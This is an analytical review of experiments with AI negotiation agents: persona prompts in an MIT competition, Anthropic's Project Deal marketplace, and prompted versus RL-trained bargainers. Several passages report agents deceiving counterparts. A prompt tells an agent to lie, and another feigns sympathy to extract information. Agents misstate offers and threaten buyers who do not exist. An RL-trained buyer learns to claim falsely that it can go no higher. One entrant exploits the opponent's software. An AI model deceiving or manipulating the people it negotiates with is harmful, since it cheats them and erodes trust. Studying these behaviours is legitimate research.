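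This is better evidence for toughness than anything in the competition, although it concerns a different game. The instruction evidently made the agent bargain longer without stopping it from reaching a deal. A separate instruction to seek more support from other players also produced a win rate of 30.9%, so toughness wasn't the only thing that helped.

### The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0

One entrant in the competition modelled an agent on Donald Trump and named it after his book *The Art of the Deal*. Its prompt, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, told the agent to lie, make personal attacks, issue ultimatums, never settle, and claim victory whatever the outcome. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away, and the agent struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations failed.

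"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt describes a therapist who has ended up in a negotiation and wants above all to build rapport. It tells the agent to ask questions, sympathize and compliment the other side, then use what it learns to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It also tells the agent to open with an extreme offer, ignore the other side's first offer and never reveal its own limit. MIT Sloan reports that the agent did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value.

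These aims are about as selfish as the ruthless agent's. Therapist 2.0 uses sympathy to get information, and a counterpart that confides in it will get a worse deal as a result. The agent is ruthless in the sense of wanting everything, but its manner is close to the opposite of harsh.

The organizers printed sample chair negotiations for six agents, each of them playing the seller. Four of these games went as follows:

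| Seller | Warmth | Dominance | First price | Result | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | $150 | No deal | $0 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | $150 | $126 and a cushion | $86, less the cushion |
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | $100 | $80 | $40 |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | $200 | No deal | $0 |

The first two sellers asked for the same price. The buyer facing The Art of the Deal offered $125 and then $120, either of which would have given the seller at least the whole surplus of $80. The Art of the Deal scornfully rejected both and insisted on $140. It also mentioned twice that it could get only $40 from the shop, revealing its weak position. The buyer then said it would buy the chair from the shop for $120.

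The buyer in this game had a simple reason to leave, since the seller wanted $20 more than the shop. A polite seller who held out for $140 should have lost the sale too, and The Art of the Deal would have earned nearly as much as Therapist 2.0 if it had taken the $125, even while being rude. This explanation is simpler than the one MIT Sloan's headline suggests, that the counterparts objected to being treated ruthlessly.

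Therapist 2.0 came down from $150 to $126 in small steps, with a compliment or a question at almost every one. So the two agents differed in willingness to concede as well as in manners, and the sample games can't show which mattered more. One could test this by letting The Art of the Deal keep its insults but accept any price above, say, $110, and forbidding Therapist 2.0 to go below $140. I expect the insults do less harm to an agent's results than the refusals to concede.

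The prompt for "Loser" was a single line telling it to be the worst negotiator possible. That agent asked for $200, volunteered that it could get only $40 from the shop and refused to change its price. The agent told to win at all costs made much the same mistakes. This comparison rests on one game per agent, each picked by the organizers as an illustration, but it is consistent with earlier studies in which tough bargainers obtained concessions and then would not sign.

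An agent's scores can match its aims only loosely, as with Mr. Nice Guy. Its prompt recommends constant sincere thanks, but also suggests offering $0 for a table in return for a vague promise of other customers, while acting as if it doesn't care about personal gain. GPT-4.5 rated the prompts, and nobody rated the agents' conduct on the same scales. The wording did affect how the agents talked, as those with warmer prompts expressed gratitude more often (a strong correlation of 0.67).

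### One small model on both sides

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played every agent. The organizers chose it because it was cheap and followed prompts closely. The second reason matters for ruthless personas because a model that follows instructions literally is likely to treat "never settle" as a ban on settling. A more capable model might treat it as advice to bargain hard and still accept $125 for a chair worth $40 to it.

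GPT-4o-mini agents also sometimes acted against their own interests. When Mr. Nice Guy offered the chair for $100, the buyer cited the shop's price of $120 and asked to pay closer to that. The buyer negotiating with Therapist 2.0 paid $6 more than the shop's price, though the deal included a cushion. In the table exercise, payoffs per deal varied more than they could have if every price had fallen between the two sides' fallbacks, so some agents must have accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

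Such counterparts can make any style look better or worse than it would against a careful opponent. AI agents differ widely in negotiating skill, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). A buyer that compares every offer with its fallback would not pay Therapist 2.0 a premium for being listened to, and would have no reason to reject a good price from a rude seller. Against such buyers, both the reward for warmth and the penalty for coldness might shrink.

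The competition also lacked a baseline. The organizers began every agent's instructions by telling it to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to rely entirely on the entrant's advice. This made the agents follow their prompts more faithfully, but it meant that no agent played as plain GPT-4o-mini. The results therefore show how The Art of the Deal ranked against its rivals, but not whether the model would have earned more with no persona.

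The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Before bargaining, it had to work out its role and objectives, rank them, decide what each issue was worth, set a walk-away price and consider what the other side probably wanted. It then wrote down an opening position, a concession plan and a bottom line. MIT Sloan points out that it could repeat this before each of its nearly 400 negotiations in an exercise, which no person would realistically do.

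NegoMate closed 81% of its negotiations, compared with about two thirds for the average finalist, and ranked in the 93rd percentile for claiming value. Its counterparts were also among the most satisfied. One of the other top earners relied partly on tricks that exploit the counterpart's software, so its success is weak evidence about personas.

The Art of the Deal lacked a walk-away price. Its prompt has nine rules about pressure and none about working out which offers are good enough to accept. NegoMate's instructions would have led a seller to compare $125 with the $40 it could get from the shop. This kind of preparation doesn't require a particular character, so an entrant could in principle have added it to the ruthless prompt.

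### Hard bargaining between people

Research on people also gives mixed results. *Being Tough or Being Nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier experiments on bargaining over a fixed sum. Hard bargainers, who demand a lot and concede little, tended to do better financially, while soft bargainers left better feelings. The financial result matches the chair exercise, where dominance helped, but not the table exercise, where it didn't.

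Selfish negotiators do worse when both sides can gain from trading concessions. In *Influence of Social Motives on Integrative Negotiation* (2000), De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon pooled 28 studies to compare selfish negotiators with ones who also cared about the other side's result. The second group solved more problems together and achieved higher joint outcomes, but only when they were reluctant to give in. Therapist 2.0 was also reluctant to give in and showed concern for the other side, though that concern was mostly feigned.

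*Psychopathic Personality Traits Predict Competitive Wins and Cooperative Losses in Negotiation* (ten Brinke, Black and colleagues, 2015) reports this contrast in callous people. They can have an advantage when one side's gain is the other's loss, but a handicap when the best result depends on finding out what the other side needs.

Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other is cold or disrespectful. Sinaceur and Tiedens' experiment on anger is consistent with Curhan's suggestion. In the chair exercise, both sides could go to a shop instead of making a deal.

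A model that plays a ruthless character and earns little may be imitating ruthless people accurately, if they also earn little in the same situation. Its low earnings would then come from the character, and more accurate imitation wouldn't raise them. Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play would predict this. For the user, the result is still performed maximization, because the persona earns no more money.

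The Art of the Deal is harder to excuse on the human evidence, however, because hard bargainers do fairly well over a fixed sum, which is what the chair negotiation involved. A skilled hard bargainer would hardly turn down an offer worth more than the entire surplus. The prompt quotes Trump as saying that he pushes hard for what he wants but sometimes settles for less. But its first rule, a few lines later, is never to settle, and the agent followed that rule in the sample game.

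## Aggressive instructions in Anthropic's Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week in a market called Project Deal. The goods were real, unlike the furniture in the MIT competition. Some employees asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that aggressive instructions had made no statistically significant difference, while the choice of model had.

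### Four copies of one market

Each employee had a budget of $100. Anthropic paid this out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the employee's agent had bought and sold. The agents traded in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software chose an agent at random for each turn, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Employees could not intervene, and agents could not consult them.

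Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees later exchanged goods based on the deals in one of the all-Opus copies, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The four copies produced 782 deals in total, at a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. The blogger dgallitelli, who worked from Anthropic's technical appendix, counts 575 items on offer in each copy, so about a third of the listings sold.

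Before the market opened, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write each agent's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. An employee named Mark wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Another, Brian, told his agent to negotiate hard when buying and to start with low offers.

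Claude read all the interviews and marked whether each person had asked for aggression. According to dgallitelli, about 41% had, or some 28 people. The label is crude, since a single label per person would count Brian as an aggressive seller even though he asked for aggression only in buying. The comparison group mixes people like Mark, who asked for kindness, with people who expressed no preference. If friendly agents did well, as warm ones did in the MIT competition, the comparison would understate how well aggressive agents do relative to agents with a plain prompt.

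The agents did follow instructions about style. An employee named Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, down on his luck, who would be much happier if he could only get the item he was bargaining for. The agent sighed at sunsets, wiped away tears and called everyone partner. While looking for a bike, it also revealed that it could spend up to $100, which a careful buyer would not disclose. A seller suggested $75 for an old folding bike, the agent pleaded poverty and offered $55, and they settled on $65.

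Anthropic cites the cowboy as a reason to doubt that poor instruction-following explains the weak effect of aggressive prompts. The example is reasonable evidence that agents follow instructions about how to talk, but an agent can talk like a cowboy without changing its offers, whereas an agent told to negotiate hard has to hold out longer or ask for more. Comparing the two groups' opening offers and concessions would be a better check on whether the aggressive agents obeyed.

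### What the aggressive owners got

The table compares Anthropic's estimates for aggressive instructions with those for the better model. The unadjusted price figure and its p-value come from dgallitelli. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives a rough range of true effects compatible with the data.

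| Comparison | Estimate | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive seller: price, unadjusted | +$6.04 | 0.052 | $0 to +$12 |
| Aggressive seller: price, adjusted for asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.40 to +$4.50 |
| Opus seller instead of Haiku: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | 0 to +13 points |
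| Opus seller instead of Haiku: price | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus buyer instead of Haiku: price paid | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

None of the estimated effects of aggressive instructions is statistically significant, and aggressive buyers actually paid slightly more. But the estimates are imprecise. The data are also compatible with aggressive buyers saving $3.40 per item, which is more than the estimated saving from using Opus. For the chance of a sale, the estimated effect of aggression is nearly as large as that of using Opus. The p-values differ so much mainly because Anthropic could measure the effect of the model more precisely.

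The design made it possible to measure the effect of the model more precisely than the effect of the instructions. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and the same person often had Opus in one copy of the experiment and Haiku in another, with the same goods and instructions. Each person's instructions stayed the same, so their effect can only be estimated by comparing different people, who also differ in what they own and want. For buyers, Anthropic compared purchases from the same seller, but one purchase might be a snowboard and the other a plush toy. Differences like that can easily hide a saving of two or three dollars.

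People chose their own agent's negotiating style, as in the MIT competition, and those who asked for aggression may have owned better things or cared more about money. Anthropic could have varied the instruction as it varied the model, by adding a line like Brian's to a person's prompt in one copy and leaving it out in another.

Still, aggressive sellers in Project Deal showed no sign of the collapse in agreements that badly hurt the results of several tough personas in the haggling experiments. They sold, if anything, slightly more often than other sellers. Brian's request was milder, as he asked for a bargaining tactic and no insults. Driving away a buyer may also have mattered less in this market, because the seller could still sell to someone else. The data can't rule out a moderate loss of sales, though, and a drop of eight percentage points would mean losing nearly a quarter of them.

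### Who set the asking price

The unadjusted gap of about $6 is the best evidence in Project Deal that aggression works, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap to the asking prices owners named in their interviews. Owners who gave aggressive instructions named prices about $26 higher on average. Whether to adjust for this difference depends on why they asked for more.

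Suppose two people each sell a lamp and would accept $10 for it:

| Invented figures | Ordinary owner | Aggressive owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable price | $10 | $10 |
| Asking price | $30 | $54 |
| Sale price | $15 | $21 |
| Share of the gap captured | 25% | 25% |

Anthropic's adjustment uses the last row, which shows how much of the gap between the owner's asking price and lowest acceptable price the agent captured. Both agents captured a quarter, so aggression added nothing on this measure. But the aggressive owner ended up with $6 more. If the two lamps are identical, the extra $6 came from asking for more, and the adjustment has removed a real benefit.

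If the second lamp is a better lamp, the adjustment is right, because any owner would have got more for it. The averages are consistent with both explanations. The $26 gap in asking prices is large in a market where the mean sale was $20, which suggests that the aggressive owners were often selling more valuable things. But people who like to haggle also tend to start high, which could explain some of the gap.

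In either case, the owner named the price before the agent wrote anything. With Jeon and colleagues' competitive persona, the model chose the opening demand, but in Project Deal the owner had already supplied much of it. The adjusted figure is therefore more relevant to someone deciding whether to add a tough sentence to a prompt, but it leaves out too much for someone deciding whether to be a tough seller in every way, including asking a high price.

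The agents had some freedom over the opening price. The same lab-grown ruby was for sale in two copies of the market. In one, an Opus agent listed it at $60 and several buyers bid it up to $65. In the other, a Haiku agent listed it at $40 and came down to $35. An aggressive agent could also have listed an item above its owner's figure, and the adjustment would not have removed the resulting gain. Evidently the aggressive agents gained little this way, or lost the gain later.

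The $0.95 figure is slightly puzzling because Anthropic's footnote describes a regression that predicts the share of the gap captured, not a dollar amount. Someone must have converted the result into dollars, perhaps by multiplying it by a typical gap, but neither the footnote nor dgallitelli's account of the appendix gives the conversion. If the typical gap were $20, for example, $0.95 would mean that aggressive sellers captured about five percentage points more of it. The conversion affects the exact dollar figure but not the conclusion that the difference was small and not significant.

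More recent evidence also suggests opening offers matter. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Haiku 4.5. In some, the agent worked alone with its user's preferences in the prompt, while in others it could consult a simulated user with the same preferences. Across all the games, more demanding opening offers went with higher payoffs. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the one Bianchi and colleagues found between opening and final prices.

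Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average, and about 36% more in NegotiationArena's buy-and-sell game. The gain fell to 7.0% when the user talked to the agent only at the start, and there was no gain when the user sent only neutral stock phrases. Project Deal allowed only the conversation at the start, so the people its agents represented may have missed part of what a demanding user can add by reacting to offers.

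Pan and colleagues also found that agents with a user misstated the offers, promised things outside the deal or made empty claims of urgency about twice as often as agents working alone. One agent with a user threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. This conduct did not correlate with payoffs. An instruction to be aggressive can produce firmer prices or this kind of bluster, and a yes-or-no label on the interview doesn't distinguish between them.

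### A better model or a tougher prompt

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so people's choice of model can't explain Opus's better results. Sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the mean price. Across the two mixed copies, people with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed copy and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

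The largest difference appeared when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer. Those deals averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Haiku sellers facing Opus buyers averaged $18.84, by dgallitelli's figures, so they did no worse against Opus buyers than Opus sellers did. These are raw averages over different goods, and Anthropic warns that even its adjusted estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals in the first place. Finding better deals would still benefit the agent's owner.

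The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer twice, for $65 when Opus did the selling and for $38 when Haiku did. It appears to be the bike that the cowboy bought. If so, a buyer who pleaded in the same voice both times paid 70% more because Opus was selling instead of Haiku.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of simulated consumer markets that Anthropic cites, also found that access to more powerful models can lead to better deals. According to dgallitelli's summary of research on such markets, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit.

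The employees could not tell how well their agents had done. They rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is even. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed copy and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Someone who asks for a ruthless agent and then reads a ruthless transcript is no better placed to judge, because they can see the agent's tone but not what another agent would have got for the same item.

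Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but acknowledges that this finding is not definitive. The conclusion fits the estimates for price, though their wide ranges make it less certain than it sounds. dgallitelli goes further and calls prompt engineering "a placebo in this context". That claim treats a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none, and it extends a result about one kind of instruction to all instructions.

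### When the author of the prompt matters

Anthropic mentions a 2025 study that points the other way. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts for agents that would haggle over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could instead trade it in for $18,000, and the buyer could instead buy from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal divided a surplus of $4,000. Each person wrote one "strategic playbook" for the buyer and another for the seller. They could test these in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them, and they earned a larger bonus the more surplus their agents captured.

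*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, describes an experiment in which about 300 people wrote playbooks for AI agents buying or selling a car. Each buyer's agent negotiated with the sellers' agents in turn. A similar number of people haggled over the same car in person. About 35% of the human deals split the surplus evenly, compared with about 14% of the agents' deals. The agents' results were thus at least as varied as people's, even though the agents all ran on one model with one goal.

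*Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that 73% of the variation in outcomes depended on who had written the prompts. The writers' measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17%, and numerical summaries of the prompts' text explained 63%. The agents received no information about the writers beyond the prompts, so the writers could have influenced outcomes only through the wording. Imas and colleagues call the skill of turning a goal into effective instructions "machine fluency".

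This contradicts Project Deal less directly than it seems to. Imas and colleagues measured the effect of the whole prompt, whereas Anthropic tested one yes-or-no feature of what people had said in an interview. A prompt can matter a great deal even if its aggressiveness matters little. In the MIT competition, too, tone explained very little of the variation in payoffs, although dominant agents earned more per deal in two exercises. We also can't tell from the 63% figure which wording earns more, because a detailed numerical summary of a text can identify its author without isolating any one tactic.

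The prompts were also very different. The car bargainers wrote out a strategy, tried it and revised it, with money at stake. Bronevetsky notes that the researchers' examples of bad prompts only set strict limits, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy and an overall goal. Anthropic's employees made a passing request to an interviewer, which Anthropic then built into its own prompt. They had no chance to see how the request worked. Some employees, like Mark, cared less about the money than about getting on with their colleagues.

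Every car negotiation had the same $4,000 to divide, so the effect of a better prompt was easy to see. In Project Deal, each person sold fewer than three items per copy on average, at prices that depended mostly on the item, so an effect of the same relative size would have been much harder to see.

The two studies disagree more sharply about models. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference to outcomes in their game, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) finds that a more capable model's advantage in dividing the surplus does not hold reliably between providers. One possible explanation is that a detailed playbook supplies strategy a weaker model would not think of, whereas a model told only vaguely to be tough has to work out what that involves, which Opus might do better than Haiku. The Slack market also required agents to find trading partners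 among hundreds of listings, which the car game did not. Giving Opus and Haiku the same tested playbooks, and then only a line like Brian's, would show whether good instructions can close the gap between them.

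## Prompted bargainers compared with calculated and trained ones

A model given a persona can earn more than one given a baseline prompt and still leave most of the available money unclaimed. Comparing two prompts won't reveal this, because both may lead to play that is far from the best possible. Some researchers have compared prompted models with a program that calculates its offers, or with the game-theoretic solution. Others have trained models directly on their earnings.

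### Trading chips with a calculating program

Qian and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the rule-based adaptive agent described earlier then played from the same starting positions, each in groups with only copies of itself.

Each of the three players starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, without talking, and the other two accept or refuse simultaneously. If both accept, the software picks one at random. Each player makes three offers and earns any increase in the total value of their chips.

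Qian and colleagues calculated the greatest possible surplus with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation under constraints. Given everyone's values, the program finds the division of chips with the highest total value that leaves nobody worse off than at the start. Suppose there are only green and red chips, and Ann values a red chip at 90 cents while Ben and Carl value it at 20. Ann should end up with all 30 red chips. The 20 that change hands each become worth 70 cents more, so the greatest possible surplus is $14. Ann has to give Ben and Carl at least four green chips each in return. Giving away her last two green chips would change who profits, but not the total.

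| Share of the greatest possible surplus | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive agent | 74% | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, refined prompt | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined prompt | 45% | 43% | 33% |

The models' prompt already included a plain instruction to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss. Even so, GPT-4o's accepted offers in the three-colour game earned it an average of only 44 cents each, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the adaptive agent. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost about 30 cents on its average accepted offer. The refined prompt, which had a model write several possible offers and choose among them, raised or lowered the totals by at most four points.

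Other players often refused the adaptive agent's offers because it asked for a lot, but it accepted any offer that left it better off. The proposer lost one turn with each refusal, but the agents learned from it. A model playing a tough persona gives up money and learns nothing when it refuses a profitable offer to stay in character.

These figures can't show how a greedy player would do against generous ones, because no group mixed different kinds of player. They also measure the group's total, which rises only when chips go to someone who values them more. GPT-4o's generosity mostly moved money between copies of the model. GPT-4o lost more by agreeing early to mediocre trades, which used up chips it could have traded better later.

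Trying to maximize profit didn't reliably help people either. It was the most common strategy participants reported to Qian and colleagues, but neither it nor an aim to collaborate correlated with what they earned.

### The equilibrium of a supply contract

The greatest possible surplus is a benchmark for the group, but not for how much one side could reasonably demand. Economists use an equilibrium for that, the outcome when each side plays its best reply to the other. Liang and Xu calculated an equilibrium for a supply contract and compared it with how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated.

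A seller makes goods for 30 each, and a buyer will sell them to consumers for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. The profits are:

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity

The best quantity equals average demand, because an unsold unit wastes 30 and a missed sale forgoes 30. With Liang and Xu's demand figures, the best contract is worth about 2,160 to the two sides together when demand is high and about 960 when it is low.

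One side proposes a contract, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer, for up to ten rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing. Delay also reduces profits, because each extra round multiplies a player's profit by that player's patience factor, which both sides know. A player with a factor of 0.9 values a profit of 1,000 at 900 after one round of delay, and a player with a factor of 0.4 values it at 400.

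A buyer with high demand has a reason to pose as one with low demand in order to pay less. In equilibrium the seller allows for this, and both sides draw the right conclusions from each other's offers. If the buyer opens, they agree at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

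When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal, and they produced 95.4% of the possible surplus before any deduction for delay. But they took almost three rounds and divided the surplus more evenly than in equilibrium. With an impatient buyer (discount factor 0.4) and a patient seller (0.9), the buyer should get about 13% of the surplus in equilibrium but got 40%. With the discount factors reversed, the buyer should get 91% but got 71%. In both cases the stronger side got much less than its equilibrium share, although it was instructed to maximize its payoff.

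Liang and Xu varied the instructions but did not test a ruthless persona. Allowing only numbers, without messages, moved the results slightly further from the equilibrium. The agreement rate fell to 96.4%, the share of possible surplus fell to 92.8%, and negotiations took a little longer. Removing all mention of patience lengthened negotiations from 3.4 to 4.0 rounds in the comparable games, with no clear effect on the surplus.

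The closest change to a tougher stance was giving an agent a patience factor different from its owner's real one. A patient bargainer can hold out longer, so overstating patience is a way to look firm. When the seller's real factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most if told it was 0.9. When it was 0.9, all nine did best with the true figure. Results for buyers were less consistent. When the buyer's real factor was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more if told they were less patient, perhaps because they settled sooner.

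So firmness helped sellers, but did not reliably help buyers. But both sides could see the number, so some of the sellers' gain may have come from buyers giving way to it. Liang and Xu also report that patience accounts for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their factors explain. Together, those factors explain only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total.

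An equilibrium strategy is the best reply to an opponent who also plays perfectly, but it may not earn the most against a weaker opponent, who may give way to much larger demands. When Liang and Xu matched top models from different providers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no ruthless persona, did best, with 67% of the surplus as buyer and 48% as seller. It opened by claiming 82% to 92%, and as a buyer it finished further above its equilibrium share than the other two models did.

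Weaker models had more basic trouble telling a profitable contract from a losing one, and a ruthless persona does not make a model better at it. GPT-4o-mini, which played every agent in the MIT competition, ended 36% of its negotiations with a contract that lost money for one side, although both sides were told to refuse such contracts. The top models never did this against copies of themselves, and did it only three times in 1,440 negotiations with one another.

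### A buyer trained on its own savings

In reinforcement learning, a model plays many negotiations, software scores each one, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Lewis and colleagues trained negotiators with selfish rewards in 2017, before the current kind of language model existed.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* applies the method to a buyer built on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba. Where a profitable deal is possible, the buyer's reward is:

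reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

The buyer gets 0 for a failed negotiation and −1 for offering more than its budget. When the seller's cost exceeds the budget, any deal scores below zero, so the buyer also has to learn when to walk away.

The buyer's strategy changed several times during 60 rounds of training. Before training, it opened close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds, its opening offers dropped sharply and it saved more. By round 20 it was so greedy that sellers kept refusing, negotiations dragged on, and its deal rate fell to the lowest point of the run. Its reward stopped growing because occasional bargains no longer made up for the negotiations that failed and earned zero. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals. After round 30 it lowered them again, but this time it made concessions and argued its case for longer, and about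 90% of its negotiations succeeded.

The deadlock resembles what happened to the disagreeable and unyielding personas, which demanded a lot and closed few deals. The trained buyer got past the deadlock because failing to reach a deal lowered its score.

The researchers then tested several buyers on 128 products that had not appeared in training, against a seller with neutral instructions:

| Buyer | Deals | Buyer's share of surplus per deal | Average reward |
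|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning at length | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 73% | 24% | 0.01 |

The untrained model's reward was close to zero partly because it offered more than its budget in about 10% of the games. For one beauty product, it had a budget of $56, opened at $50 and was willing to pay the full $56 by its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, and then falsely said it could go no higher, although it had $26 left. The seller accepted. The buyer had learned to bluff from a reward that depended only on money and format.

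Deals failed more often against a stronger seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of its negotiations, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer still earned more, with a reported reward of 0.41 compared with 0.18. The published figures are slightly inconsistent because 0.41 appears as both the trained buyer's share per deal and its average reward, which should be lower since a quarter of its negotiations failed. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the average reward was about 0.31, still well above the GPT-5.4 buyer's.

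The study also has some of the better evidence for a ruthless persona. When the researchers told the seller to be mean and threatening, the GPT-5.4 buyer's share per deal fell from 44% to 14%, and its average reward fell from 0.40 to 0.13. These figures imply that about 90% of the negotiations still ended in a deal. The seller therefore became more effective at maximizing its payoff, with its average share of the available surplus rising from about 52% to 78%. Begging hardly helped, unlike in NegotiationArena. The persona may have made the seller firmer on price as well as ruder, so the insults may not have caused the gain.

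The insulting seller did much better than the unyielding one. This fits the sample games from the MIT competition, where refusing to concede seemed to do more harm than rudeness did. The trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.50 against the insulting seller, much better than GPT-5.4 did.

### Sellers trained on contracts with many terms

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, some of which could benefit both sides. The sellers were four sizes of Google's open Gemma 4 model, from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 if there was no deal. Each trained seller negotiated 1,152 times against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which it had not faced in training.

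When all four model sizes were trained with the same settings, the gain over the untrained model ranged from almost nothing for the smallest to 0.078 for the largest. Larger training steps helped all four, and the 12-billion-parameter model then reached 0.601, compared with 0.515 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.504 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the seller's role. Most of that lead came from training, because the untrained version scored 0.525, only slightly more than the other two.

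The larger sellers learned to name terms in their first message. The 12-billion-parameter model did so in 2% of negotiations before training and in 77% afterwards. The sellers would have scored about 0.75 if the buyers had accepted these openings unchanged, and they ended up roughly 0.13 lower. This looks like the familiar tactic of opening high and conceding. That tactic can't fully explain the gains from training, because the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most and opened this way in only 21% of negotiations.

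Under the original settings, the two largest sellers took about 90% of their gain from the buyer's share. With larger training steps, only about half came from the buyer, and the rest from contracts that raised the two sides' combined gain. A selfish reward can lead a model to create value as well as take it, as long as the game offers trades that help both sides.

In every comparison, the trained seller and its untrained version each closed at least 969 of the 1,152 negotiations, or 84%. The sellers had a strong reason to agree, because even their worst contract scored better than no deal. A seller trained with a good alternative to a deal might walk away more often.

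The gains were also less certain outside the kinds of contract used in training. Tabacof and Joglekar kept used-car sales out of training, and on those sales only two of the eight main trained sellers improved by more than chance could easily explain. With just 128 negotiations per seller, the test could have missed modest gains. The researchers also trained each version only once, and another run might turn out differently.

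Training also helped in a market with several buyers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports that a seller rewarded for its earnings learned to open high and to test which buyers could pay more. It earned substantially more surplus than leading models without this training. According to Tabacof and Joglekar, the study concludes that such training improves earnings more effectively than making the model larger. But in their own experiments, every 2.3-billion-parameter seller they trained still scored below the untrained 12-billion-parameter one.

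### Told to want more, or trained on getting more

A prompt can instruct a model to seek more without explaining how to get it. In both the chip game and the supply game, the models were clearly told to maximize and given all the numbers they needed, yet their demands were still too low. A ruthless persona can correct that, but the prompt doesn't specify how much toughness the other side will tolerate. Models learn this in training, through thousands of scored attempts. The Art of the Deal, the MIT entry that turned down $125 for its chair, had no such training.

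Trained bargainers don't have to sound ruthless. In a sample car negotiation, Tabacof and Joglekar's 12-billion-parameter seller warmly thanks the buyer for keeping the premium interior, then also asks for a service plan and accessories. The reward depended on the contract, with small deductions for bad formatting and long negotiations, so rudeness by itself earned no reward.

What a model learns in training depends on its opponents. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller for ten times as many steps, its average score rose, but mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the buyers it had trained with, and much less against Claude Sonnet 5. In the negotiations that failed, it kept making counteroffers without conceding anything. It had become about as stubborn as a cutthroat persona but stayed polite, beginning more than half of its messages with "I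 appreciate".

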